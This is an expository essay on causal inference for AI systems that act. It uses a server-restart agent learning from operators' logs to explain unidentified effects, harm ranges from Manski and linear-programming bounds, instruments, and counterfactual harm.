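# Acting safely when the causal model of an AI system's actions is not identified

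## Why data can leave the effects of an action undetermined

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies what an action would cause, as distinct from what usually accompanies it. It relies on data and on assumptions about how the data arose. Sometimes these determine an action's effect, but often several causal models fit every observation equally well and predict different effects. This matters for an AI system that takes actions, and for the people who oversee it, because one model may imply a small chance that a proposed action would cause a disaster while another implies a large one.

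When several causal models fit its data, a system can still act with some safety. It can work out the range of harm those models allow and choose an action by a rule that takes the whole range into account. The width of the range depends on the source of the ambiguity, and more data of the same kind will usually not narrow it.

### Seeing and doing

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the mechanisms that determine each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the unobserved causes. A graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect shows which variables enter which mechanism. The model generates data by drawing the unobserved causes from their distribution and running the mechanisms. From these data we can calculate P(h | x), the frequency of harm among the cases in which the action happened to be x.

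An intervention, written do(x), sets the action to x from outside. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, represents it by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. P(h | do(x)) is the probability of harm in the altered model. This replacement cuts X off from its usual causes, so the factors that used to lead people to choose x are no longer correlated with it.

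An action can be associated with better outcomes in the data and still make outcomes worse on average. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Physicians prescribe a certain drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. But only 25 per cent of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. Treated patients survive more often in the records because physicians gave the drug mostly to the people it helped.

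### A server and its logs

Suppose an AI agent looks after a server and can either restart it (X = 1) or leave it alone (X = 0). Let H = 1 stand for an outage. The agent has the logs of the human operators who used to make this choice. They restarted the server in 40 per cent of cases (P(X=1) = 0.4). Outages followed in 5 per cent of the cases where they restarted it (P(H=1 | X=1) = 0.05) and 10 per cent of the cases where they left it alone (P(H=1 | X=0) = 0.10). The overall outage rate was therefore 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08.

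Here are two causal models that generate exactly these logs. In both, the randomness in each mechanism comes from unobserved causes, which act like a separate throw of dice for each variable.

- The no-signal model: X = 1 with probability 0.4, for reasons unconnected with the state of the server (a rota, say). H = 1 with probability 0.05 if X = 1 and 0.10 if X = 0.
- The hidden-signal model: an unrecorded signal S equals 1 with probability 0.4, meaning that a restart is safe just now. The operators follow it without exception, so X = S. H = 1 with probability 0.05 after a restart when S = 1, with probability 0.80 after a restart when S = 0, and with probability 0.10 whenever the server is left alone.

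In the hidden-signal model, every logged restart took place while the signal was favourable, so the log does not reflect the 0.80 probability of an outage after a restart in the unfavourable state. An agent that restarts without access to the signal will do so in the unfavourable state 60 per cent of the time, so its outage probability is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.50.

| Quantity | No-signal model | Hidden-signal model |
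|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P(H=1 \| X=1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(H=1 \| X=0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(H=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| P(H=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Restarting halves the risk in one model and multiplies it by five in the other. The logs are consistent with any probability in place of 0.80, because no operator ever restarted against the signal.

### What it takes to identify an effect

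Pearl defines a quantity as identified, under a stated set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data distribution also give that quantity the same value. The two server models generate the same data distribution but give different values for P(H=1 | do(X=1)), so the logs alone do not identify it. Assuming that restarts come before outages and that no unrecorded variable influences both rules out the hidden-signal model and gives an effect of 0.05, but we cannot check this assumption from the logs.

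*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives conditions under which the observed frequency equals the effect of acting, given a recorded history. The outcome observed after an action must be the same as if that action had been set from outside (consistency). Among cases with the same history, the choice of action must carry no information about how either action would turn out (conditional exchangeability). Every action considered must also have a positive probability in that history (positivity). The hidden-signal model violates exchangeability because the operators' choice to restart is itself evidence that restarting was safe.

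Without any assumptions, observational data never determine the effects of all interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every causal model there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects for some intervention. This holds even when the data show no association. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery behave like two independent fair coins. These data fit a treatment with no effect, but they fit equally well a treatment that would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters if everyone received it.

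### Hidden confounders

A confounder, such as the signal S, is an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. In the medical example, the confounder is natural resistance, which affects survival directly and affects the prescription through blood pressure. If the records include blood pressure, the analyst can correct for this by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same reading, then weighting the results by how common each reading is. This gives the correct figures of 25 and 40 per cent. Without the blood-pressure records, the analyst cannot make this correction.

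Who could observe the missing variable also matters. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), on machines that imitate experts, separates confounders the expert could observe, a kind of privileged information, from those the expert could not, which add noise to the demonstrations. The server signal is privileged information. This is the more dangerous case, because the better the operators used the signal, the safer a restart looks in their logs.

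Selection resembles confounding, but the association comes from how someone collects the data. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) describes a mechanic who examines only cars that will not start. Among those cars, one with a healthy battery is more likely to have a broken starter, though neither part's condition affects the other's.

### Arrows that could point either way

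Suppose now that the log records that a restart and an outage occurred in the same hour, but not which came first. Outages might then influence restarts, because operators busy with an outage have less time for routine restarts. In one such model, the probability of an outage is 0.08, and operators restart in 25 per cent of hours with an outage and about 41 per cent of hours without one. This model reproduces the logs exactly, but restarting has no effect on outages in it, so P(H=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.08, the same as if the agent did not restart.

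Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016) point out in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* that any joint distribution of two variables X and Y factors both as P(X)P(Y | X) and as P(Y)P(X | Y), and that a suitably chosen hidden confounder can also reproduce it.

With more variables, patterns of conditional independence narrow the set of possible causal graphs. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. A Markov equivalence class is the set of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences among the observed variables. The graphs X → H and H → X imply none, so they share a class, and no test of independence can distinguish them. For three variables, the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026)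 lists X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y as equivalent, since in each X and Y are independent given Z. The graph X → Z ← Y, where two arrows collide, implies a different pattern and so belongs to a different class. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) restates a simple test, due to Chickering, for whether reversing an arrow keeps a graph in its class. In a graph without cycles or hidden variables, an arrow from v to w can be reversed in this way exactly when v and w have the same parents, not counting v as a parent of w. In X → H neither variable has any other parent, so the arrow is reversible.

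Equivalent graphs can predict very different effects for the same action. Bareinboim and colleagues build two models with identical observational distributions, one with the graph X → Z → Y and the other with X ← Z ← Y. If each link transmits its value correctly 90 per cent of the time, setting X to 1 in the first model makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82. In the second model the probability stays at 0.5, because X does not affect Y.

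Extra assumptions can sometimes establish the direction of a causal link. The easiest way is to use a reliable timestamp. Assumptions about the shape of the mechanisms are a weaker substitute. They can work, for instance, when effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian (not bell-shaped). But *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that equivalent graphs can generate the same distributions when the noise is Gaussian. The likelihood then cannot distinguish them. Mooij and colleagues tested several such methods on 100 real pairs of variables with known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best, which assumes that noise is added to the effect, was right 63 per cent of the time, give or take 10 percentage points.

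Chalupka and colleagues instead assume that the true probabilities come from flat priors. Applied to the server logs, their formula gives a ratio of about 3.3 to 1 in favour of "outages influence restarts" over the reverse. This is a weak basis for action because, by their own estimate, the method errs on about 40 per cent of pairs of two-valued variables even when its assumptions hold, and it can be wrong every time if the probabilities come from other priors.

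### Actions nobody tried

If the operators never took an action x, such as switching to a backup machine, then P(X = x) is zero and P(h | x) is undefined. Any model of the rest of the system can then be combined with any assumption about what the switch would do. Yu lists this as a separate source of ambiguity from hidden variables, because recording more variables does not resolve it.

The server example also contains such a case. If someone finds the signal and adds it to the logs, the confounder is no longer hidden, but no operator in the logs ever restarted while S = 0, so the outage rate for that combination remains unknown. The only change is that the agent can now restrict itself to restarting when S = 1, where it has evidence.

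In practice, learning can fail when the data has a gap in coverage. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested game-playing agents trained on demonstrations of Atari games with part of the screen masked. In Boxing, the right half was masked, and the stronger demonstrator happened to fight there. None of the algorithms tested learned to play from those demonstrations, including the paper's own, which was designed to cope with confounding.

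### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Ordinary statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. With 1,000 logged decisions, 400 of them restarts, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 5 per cent outage rate is about 2 percentage points. With a million decisions it is less than a tenth of a point. The gap between the two server models stays at 45 points, because each model fits the longer log as well as it fit the shorter one. Pearl draws the same contrast in Bayesian terms, noting that the influence of a prior belief about a statistical parameter tends to fade as the sample grows, while sensitivity to causal assumptions stays substantial however large the sample.

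*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a lower bound on error, called the observational floor. If two models fit the data equally well but disagree about an intervention, a learning method receives the same data whichever model is true. It therefore returns the same answer, which cannot be close to both models' predictions. In the worst case, its expected error about interventions is at least half of the largest disagreement among the models that fit. The bound depends on the data only through which configurations have appeared, so repeating those configurations does not lower it. By the same reasoning, any single estimate of P(H=1 | do(X=1)) from the server's logs is off by at least 0.225 in one of the two models.

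Testing on held-out data does not expose the problem either. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' labels differed from those implied by shape on 26 per cent of the edits, the same rate as if they had labelled by hue. A different kind of data helps, such as data from an experiment, as does an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

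### Agents that learn from what others did

AI agents often learn from records of actions that somebody else chose, such as driving footage, operators' logs and demonstrations with a robot arm. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so in the records P(prize | box 1) = 1 and P(prize | box 2) = 1. For a system that imitates the expert without that knowledge, P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. If the system treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it correctly would the expert's, it becomes certain of a prize whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues distinguish this "self-delusion" from observational confounding, because even a system with a perfect model of the expert's behaviour can make this error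 once it starts choosing for itself.

In the server example, such mistakes could cause more outages. An agent trained to copy the operators learns to restart 40 per cent of the time, but without the signal it restarts at the wrong moments. If the hidden-signal model is true, the agent's outage rate is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26, compared with 0.08 for the operators. Under the same model, an agent that tries to improve on the operators by always taking the action with fewer logged outages has an outage rate of 0.50. Planning with a learned predictive model of the environment (a "world model") does not avoid this problem. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, treat a prediction conditioned on an action as the effect of taking it only under conditions like Yu's, including that the actions were randomised or free of unrecorded confounding. Otherwise, it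 is only a prediction about cases like the recorded ones.

Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* makes the general point that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models if the data do not cover all possible interventions. Bengio equates these models with the Markov equivalence class of causal graphs, which understates the difficulty, because knowing the graph may not be enough. Changing the 0.80 in the hidden-signal model to 0.05 while keeping every arrow leaves the logs exactly the same but removes the danger. His main worry is that maximum likelihood (choosing the model under which the data are most probable) and reinforcement learning are likely to settle on one explanation and ignore the rest, since their objectives do not penalize doing so. An agent that settled on the no-signal model would put the risk of a restart at 5 per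 cent, and would be very confident of this after a million log entries, when the true risk could be ten times as high.

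## The set of models the data allow and the range of harm it predicts

Instead of settling on one causal model, a system can keep all those that fit its data. The compatible set consists of every causal model that reproduces the data distribution and satisfies whatever assumptions someone is prepared to defend. For an action x and a harm h, the harm range runs between two numbers:

- the minimum of P_M(h | do(x)) over all models M in the compatible set
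- the maximum of P_M(h | do(x)) over the same models

P_M is probability according to model M. If the effect of the action is identified, the lowest and highest probabilities of harm are equal. Adding an assumption can only remove models from the set, so it may narrow the range but cannot widen it. The true probability of harm lies within the range as long as the assumptions hold. Both server models reproduce the logs, so the range for a restart must include their two probabilities of harm, 0.05 and 0.50.

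### Bounds that hold whatever the causes

The compatible set usually contains infinitely many models, but a few lines of algebra can be enough to find the lowest and highest probabilities of harm they predict. The economist Charles Manski derived these bounds in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) presents his argument for a binary action and a binary outcome. Let H_x be the outcome a case would have if the action were x, so that P(H_x = 1) = P(h | do(x)).

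1. Split the cases by the action people actually took: P(H_x = 1) = P(H_x = 1 | X = x) P(X = x) + P(H_x = 1 | X ≠ x) P(X ≠ x).
2. Where people took x, the recorded outcome is the outcome of x (the consistency condition). The product P(H_x = 1 | X = x) P(X = x) is therefore P(h, x), the share of all cases in which people took x and harm followed.
3. Where people did something else, nobody saw what x would have done. P(H_x = 1 | X ≠ x) could be anything from 0 to 1.
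4. Putting in 0 and then 1 gives P(h, x) ≤ P(h | do(x)) ≤ P(h, x) + P(not x).

For the server, the calculation goes as follows.

| Action | Share of all cases with this action and an outage | Share of cases with the other action | Harm range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 to 0.62 |
| Leave alone | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.46 |

The data allow a restart to have an outage probability even higher than the 0.50 in the hidden-signal model. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, calls the limits on this probability the natural bounds, credits them to James Robins as well as Manski, and notes that they hold for any causal structure. They therefore cover models with hidden confounders as well as the model in which outages influence restarts, where both actions have an outage probability of 0.08.

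The width of the range is P(not x), so it depends only on how often people took the action. If they took it in 1 per cent of cases, the highest possible harm is at least 0.99, even if no harm was ever observed. If they never took it, the range is 0 to 1. Without a further assumption, these bounds therefore cannot narrow the possible harm of a new action proposed by an AI system.

Nor can the bounds establish which of two actions is safer. The difference P(h | do(X=1)) − P(h | do(X=0)) is lowest when restarting is as safe as the logs permit and leaving the server alone is as dangerous as they permit. For the server that is 0.02 − 0.46 = −0.44, and at the other extreme it is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56. In general, the two ends are:

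- lowest difference: −[P(H=1, X=0) + P(H=0, X=1)]
- highest difference: P(H=1, X=1) + P(H=0, X=0)

The four probabilities account for every logged case, so they add up to 1, and the range always has a width of 1. Without any data the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, so the logs halve the range. The range still always includes zero, because probabilities are not negative, which makes the lowest difference at most zero and the highest at least zero.

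Bellot and Chiappa's *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding* extends the natural bounds to any policy, meaning a rule that gives each action a probability, which may depend on what the agent observes. An agent that restarts 40 per cent of the time, as the operators did, but without seeing their signal, would have an outage rate of at least 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.044 and at most 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.524. The operators' rate was 0.08, so imitating them in this way could make outages more than six times as common.

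Ranges this wide are often too wide to act on, so people narrow them with assumptions about how strong the confounding could be. Suppose an engineer can argue that, when operators held back, restarts would have caused outages at most 20 per cent of the time. The upper end of the range for a restart then falls from 0.62 to 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14. Nobody can test the 20 per cent figure from the logs, so the new upper end is only as reliable as the engineer's argument. Bellot and Chiappa point to a large literature on sensitivity assumptions of this kind.

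### Sharp bounds

A bound of 0 to 1 is correct for any probability but useless. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that a good bound needs. A bound is valid if it contains the true value for every model that fits the data and the assumptions. It is sharp if it is also the tightest valid bound, which means that each end is the true value in at least one of those models.

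The natural bounds for the server are sharp, as small changes to the hidden-signal model show. Nobody restarted the server against the signal, so the logs fit any outage probability for that case, not only the model's 0.80. Varying it from 0 to 1 gives every value of P(H=1 | do(X=1)) from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62. Nobody left the server alone when the signal favoured a restart either, and varying the outage probability for that case from 0 to 1 gives every value from 0.06 to 0.46 for the overall outage probability of leaving it alone.

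An invalid bound is dangerous because the real risk can lie outside it. A valid bound that is not sharp is safe, but a cautious system using it would reject actions that are acceptable under every compatible model. A model that attains the bound is also useful because it describes a specific way for things to go wrong. Here the engineers would learn that a 0.62 risk requires operators who restart the server only when it is fairly safe, and a server that fails whenever someone restarts it at any other time. They may know enough about the server to rule this out. If they don't, they cannot dismiss the 0.62 as too pessimistic, because a server like that would have produced the logs they have.

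### Response types and linear programming

For more complicated problems, someone has to search the compatible set, and it is not obvious how to search through all possible hidden variables. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, get round this by sorting cases according to how they would respond. Whatever the hidden causes are, and however many there are, they can affect a two-valued outcome of a two-valued action in only four ways. On any given occasion the server belongs to one of four response types:

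- never: no outage under either action
- restart-only: an outage if someone restarts it, otherwise none
- idle-only: an outage if everyone leaves it alone, otherwise none
- always: an outage under either action

A causal model then reduces to a list of proportions, one for each combination of response type and action taken. The logs constrain these proportions but do not uniquely determine them.

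| What the log records | Share of cases | Response types that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, outage | 0.02 | restart-only, always |
| Restart, no outage | 0.38 | never, idle-only |
| Left alone, outage | 0.06 | idle-only, always |
| Left alone, no outage | 0.54 | never, restart-only |

Each row is a linear equation in the unknown proportions. The probability of an outage if the agent restarts is the total share of restart-only and always cases, which is also linear. Minimising or maximising it subject to these constraints is therefore a linear programme, a standard problem that software solves reliably. This example is small enough to solve by hand. The probability is highest if all of the 0.54 are restart-only cases and all of the 0.06 are always cases, which together with the remaining 0.02 gives 0.62. It is lowest if the 0.54 are never cases and the 0.06 are idle-only cases, which leaves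 only the 0.02. This minimum and maximum are again Manski's bounds.

An advantage of the method is that further knowledge can be added as constraints. In Balke and Pearl's example, Ann's presence at a party influences whether Bob comes. Someone who believes that Bob never stays away out of spite can set the proportion of the spiteful type to zero. Similarly, an engineer might give an assurance that restarting the server never causes an outage that would not have happened anyway. The restart-only proportion is then zero, the harm range for restarting shrinks to 0.02–0.08, and the range for leaving the server alone becomes 0.08–0.46. Restarting is therefore at least as safe in every remaining model. This conclusion depends on that one assumption, and is wrong if the hidden-signal model is true.

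A linear programme also has a companion problem, called its dual. Boushehrian and colleagues point out that every admissible solution of the dual gives a valid bound, and the best one gives the sharp bound. For the server, the dual argument for the upper bound starts from the 38 per cent of cases in which the operators restarted and no outage followed. A restart does no harm in those cases, so it can do harm in at most 62 per cent. Dual solutions are useful when a search has to stop early. The models found so far establish only a minimum width for the range, while a dual solution guarantees a maximum width, which is the result to rely on for safety purposes.

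The problem can become non-linear when the assumptions make several response types independent of one another, because the quantity of interest can then involve products of proportions. Balke and Pearl warn that an optimiser may then stop at a local minimum or maximum and produce false bounds. A search that misses the worst model always gives a range that is too narrow and understates the worst possible harm.

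### Sixteen types

An instrument is a variable that influences the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is independent of the hidden causes. The usual example, which Balke and Pearl use, is a clinical trial in which a coin toss decides which patients are assigned a drug, but some patients do not comply. The toss influences who takes the drug and affects recovery only through the drug.

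With an instrument, people differ in when they take the drug (never, only if assigned it, only if not assigned it, or always) and in which of the four ways above their health responds to it. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 types, and the method allows any combination of proportions because one hidden cause may affect both compliance and health. The data consist of eight frequencies, one for each combination of drug and outcome in each of the two assigned groups, and each frequency is the sum of four of the sixteen proportions. For instance, people in the unassigned group who took nothing and stayed well must be of a type that takes the drug never or only if assigned it, and that falls ill never or only because of the drug. The linear programme finds the lowest and highest harm possible when the sixteen proportions are non-negative, add up to 1 and match the eight frequencies.

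Balke and Pearl apply this to an invented case. The firm that markets an antacid called PeptAid posts free samples to a random 10 per cent of households in a city. Half of the people who take the drug develop ulcers, compared with 26 per cent of those who do not. Ulcers also develop in 81 per cent of people who received a sample, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. Both comparisons make the drug look harmful, but the bounds show that on average it prevents ulcers. The ulcer rate would be between 45 and 52 per cent if everyone took the drug, and between 67 and 68 per cent if nobody did. People who received a sample had more ulcers because only 31 per cent of them took the drug, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

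Applying Manski's bounds to each group separately, and keeping only the values allowed by both, would not have shown this. It puts the proportion who would have an ulcer if they took the drug between 0.32 and 0.68, which leaves the sign of the effect open. The linear programme raises the lower bound to 0.45 because it requires the same sixteen proportions to fit the data from both groups. Among people who received a sample, 81 per cent developed an ulcer, and each of them either would have an ulcer if they took the drug or would have one only if they did not. In the group without a sample, people who would have an ulcer only without the drug must be either takers who stayed well (32 per cent) or non-takers with an ulcer (4 per cent), so they make up at most 36 per cent. Because samples were assigned at random, this limit applies to everyone, and at least 81 − 36 = 45 per cent would have an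 ulcer if they took the drug.

The server's owners could create an instrument by prompting the operators to restart on randomly chosen occasions. Suppose the hidden-signal model is true and a prompt makes operators also restart in half of the unfavourable states. The logs without a prompt look the same as before. With a prompt, operators restart 70 per cent of the time. Restarts followed by an outage make up 26 per cent of all prompted cases, and outages on a server left alone make up another 3 per cent. Balke and Pearl's formulas now put the probability of an outage between 0.26 and 0.56 for restarting and, as before, between 0.06 and 0.46 for leaving the server alone. This rules out the no-signal model, in which the probability of an outage after restarting is 0.05. The probability for restarting minus the probability for leaving the server alone could still be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.50,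 so the data show that restarting carries a serious risk but not that it is the worse choice. Operators also cause real outages by following the prompts.

Data can also contradict the assumptions behind an instrument. Suppose operators restarted without an outage in 60 per cent of unprompted cases, and restarted with an outage in 50 per cent of prompted ones. If the prompts are random and act only through the restart, restarting would have to be harmless on at least 60 per cent of occasions and harmful on at least 50 per cent, which is impossible. No set of proportions satisfies the constraints, so the compatible set is empty. Boushehrian and colleagues show that data falsify the instrumental model exactly when this happens. If a system's compatible set is empty, one of its assumptions is false, and it should not trust any range computed from them.

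The linear programme grows quickly as variables gain more values, which limits how far the method goes.

### When the graph itself is uncertain

The direction of the causal arrows may also be unknown. Suppose the server log has no timestamps, but someone can vouch that there are no hidden confounders. Then only two graphs are possible. If restarts influence outages, the outage probability is 0.05 with a restart and 0.10 without. If outages influence restarts, the outage probability is 0.08 with or without a restart. The compatible models now give two possible effects instead of a continuous range.

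Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, turn this into a general method known as IDA. They wanted to use data from unmodified bacteria to find out which genes to knock out to change the production of vitamin B2. Their method first estimates the Markov equivalence class from conditional independences, then computes the effect of the chosen variable on the outcome for each graph in the class. If relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, this effect is the variable's coefficient in an ordinary regression of the outcome on the variable and its parents in the graph, or zero if the outcome is one of those parents.

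In one of their illustrative models, the effect of changing a variable depends heavily on the causal graph. X2 influences X1 and X3 with strength 0.8 each, and the outcome is Y = −X1 + 2X2 − X3 plus noise, with all three causes scaled to have variance 1. Observational data can't distinguish this graph from two others, the chains X1 → X2 → X3 and X3 → X2 → X1. Raising X2 by one unit changes Y by 0.4 if X2 comes first and by 1.2 in either chain. Raising X1 by one unit changes Y by −0.04 if X1 starts the chain and by −1 in the other two graphs. A regression of Y on all three variables would give X2 a coefficient of 2, which is not its total effect under any of the graphs.

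Both values on the list for X2 are positive, so raising X2 raises Y by at least 0.4, though the exact effect is unknown. X1 lowers Y in every graph, but the effect may be close to zero. Maathuis and colleagues rank genes by the smallest absolute value on the list, since the true effect is at least that large. This suits a search for promising experiments, but someone worried about harm would look at the largest harmful value.

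Maathuis and colleagues estimate that listing every graph in a class becomes impractical beyond about ten variables, so they work locally. They go through the possible sets of parents for the variable they want to change, discard those that would create a new pair of colliding arrows at that variable, and run one regression for each remaining set. They prove that this gives the same distinct values as the full enumeration. However, it loses how many graphs produce each value and which effects of different variables belong to the same graph. The second loss can matter when comparing actions. In the server example without timestamps, the graphs that give 0.05 for restarting give 0.10 for leaving the server alone, and none of them gives 0.08.

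An agent may also change several settings at once. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Maathuis, 2014) extends the approach to these joint interventions, for which the purely local shortcut no longer works. For single interventions, the list is guaranteed to contain the true effect if the data come from a linear model without hidden variables. This is a strong assumption. Under the hidden-signal model, the true outage probability of a restart is 0.50, but the list for the server contains only 0.05 and 0.08.

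Bellot's method starts from a partial ancestral graph, which summarizes all the causal graphs, including those with hidden confounders, that imply the observed independences. Some of its edges are known to be free of confounding, and others have ends marked as undecided. The algorithm breaks the effect into parts, computes the parts that are identified and bounds the rest. If there are only two variables, such as restarts and outages, and they are statistically dependent, there are no independences to use, so the algorithm returns the natural bounds.

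With more variables, Bellot's bounds can be much narrower than the natural bounds. In one example, an intervention fixes three variables at once. The natural bounds leave a range as wide as the share of cases that lack this exact combination of values, while Bellot's range is only as wide as the share in which one particular variable has a different value. Bellot also uses published data on signalling proteins in cells to bound the effects of switching off the protein PKC. Under this intervention, the probability that three other proteins all show low activity lies between 0.02 and 0.09, and the probability that all three show high activity lies between 0.11 and 0.31. Biologists' consensus network would give single figures of 0.04 and 0.19, which fall inside these ranges.

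The narrower ranges depend on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph and not a coincidence. Without it, Bellot notes, the method falls back to the natural bounds. Such coincidences can have a systematic cause. If a thermostat works perfectly, the furnace's output is unrelated to the indoor temperature, even though the furnace keeps the house warm. Skilled operators can hide the effects of their actions in the same way, so faithfulness is especially doubtful in records of people who were good at avoiding harm. Bellot's bounds are valid under the assumption but not known to be the tightest possible in general, and the protein figures do not account for sampling error.

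### Separating ambiguity from sampling error

All the ranges above assume that the data distribution is known exactly. Real logs are finite, so a range computed from them combines sampling error, which more logs would reduce, with ambiguity about the causal model, which would remain. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*.

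The method starts with a confidence set, a collection of data distributions that contains the true one with, say, 95 per cent probability. Each distribution has its own range of possible effects. Values in all of these ranges form the inner region, and more records cannot rule them out, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. Values in only some of the ranges form an outer band, which more records may eliminate.

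With 1,000 logged decisions, the lower end of the harm range for a restart is 0.02, plus or minus about 0.01, and the upper end is 0.62, plus or minus 0.03. The inner region therefore runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.59, and the outer band extends from 0.01 to 0.65. With a million decisions, the margins shrink to about 0.001 or less, and the inner region grows towards the full range of 0.02 to 0.62, because more data make it clearer which harm values the logs cannot rule out.

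Rahman and colleagues derive a procedure for choosing between actions from this, based on the difference between their effects.

- If the whole range, outer band included, lies on one side of zero, choose the better action.
- If the inner region has zero in its interior, stop collecting the same kind of data and measure something new, such as an instrument.
- Otherwise, collect more records.

For the server with 1,000 decisions, the inner region for the difference runs from about −0.41 to 0.53. More logs of the same kind would not usefully narrow this range.

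To compute the regions, the researchers pick about 100 distributions from the confidence set. For each one, they train neural networks, arranged according to the causal graph, to reproduce the distribution while making the effect as large or as small as possible. In a simulation with 1,000 samples and a hidden confounder, three existing methods all gave a range of about −0.35 to 0.64 for the effect but didn't indicate how to improve it. The new method found an inner region of −0.26 to 0.56, which meant that new variables were needed. Adding one instrument narrowed the inner region to between 0.02 and 0.44. With a second instrument and 10,000 samples, the whole range was above zero at 90 per cent confidence, so the decision was clear. In another simulation, all the confounders were recorded, so the effect was identified, and the method found no inner region, correctly indicating that more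 samples would help.

Rahman and colleagues also used records of about 92,000 families to ask whether having more than two children affects whether a mother works. Going from 1,000 records to all 92,000 cut the combined width of the outer band from 0.16 to 0.04. But the inner region for the probability of working, if everyone had more than two children, grew from 0.20–0.87 to 0.14–0.87. They then added as an instrument whether the first two children are the same sex, since parents are more likely to have a third child when they are. With the instrument and only 2,000 records, the inner region for the difference between a larger and a smaller family was −0.33 to 0.22. Without it, all 92,000 records gave a wider region of −0.57 to 0.36. Rahman and colleagues take the result with the instrument to suggest that larger families reduce mothers' work, in line with an earlier study, but the range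 still includes zero and so does not establish the direction of the effect.

The guarantees depend on a thorough search, because the computed range can be too narrow if the chosen distributions miss an extreme one or the networks fail to reach the true maximum. The method also assumes discrete variables and a known causal graph. If the graph is uncertain, the system would have to repeat the calculation for every graph it cannot exclude and take the lowest and highest values.

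## When harm means being worse off than one would have been

The harm ranges above describe how often an outage follows an action. A large randomised trial would reduce each range to a single number, because a coin toss would decide each restart independently of the operators' signal. But people often use "harm" to mean counterfactual harm, where someone ends up worse off than they would have been under another action. In this sense, a restart followed by a server failure harms the server's owner only if the server would otherwise have kept running. Even a perfect trial does not determine how common counterfactual harm is.

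### What a trial leaves open

Suppose the owners have a large fleet of servers and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to restart it. Let p1 be the outage rate among the restarted servers and p0 the rate among those left alone. The servers that restarting harms are those of the restart-only type. The owners see only one of each server's two possible outcomes, because they can't both restart it and leave it alone. According to *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), the difficulty is that a trial gives the distribution of outcomes under each action, but not which outcomes belong to the same unit.

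The response types show how far the two rates constrain the answer. Let r be the share of restart-only servers, and let a be the share that fail under either action.

1. A restarted server fails if it is of either type, so p1 = r + a.
2. Every server counted in a also fails when left alone, so a is at most p0. Therefore r is at least p1 − p0, and it cannot be negative.
3. Restart-only servers fail when restarted, so r is at most p1. They keep running when left alone, so r is also at most 1 − p0.

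Together these give the Fréchet bounds, max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ r ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0). They are sharp.

| Data | Outage rate if restarted | Outage rate if left alone | Share harmed by restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operators' logs alone | 0.02 to 0.62 | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Trial, if the no-signal model is true | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Trial, if the hidden-signal model is true | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
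| Trial with equal outage rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

In the second row, restarting halves the outage rate. It may do so by rescuing 5 servers in every 100 and harming none, or by rescuing 10 and bringing down 5 others that would have been fine. In the last row, the average effect is zero. Restarting may make no difference to any server, or it may rescue half the fleet and bring down the other half. A larger trial would not distinguish between these possibilities.

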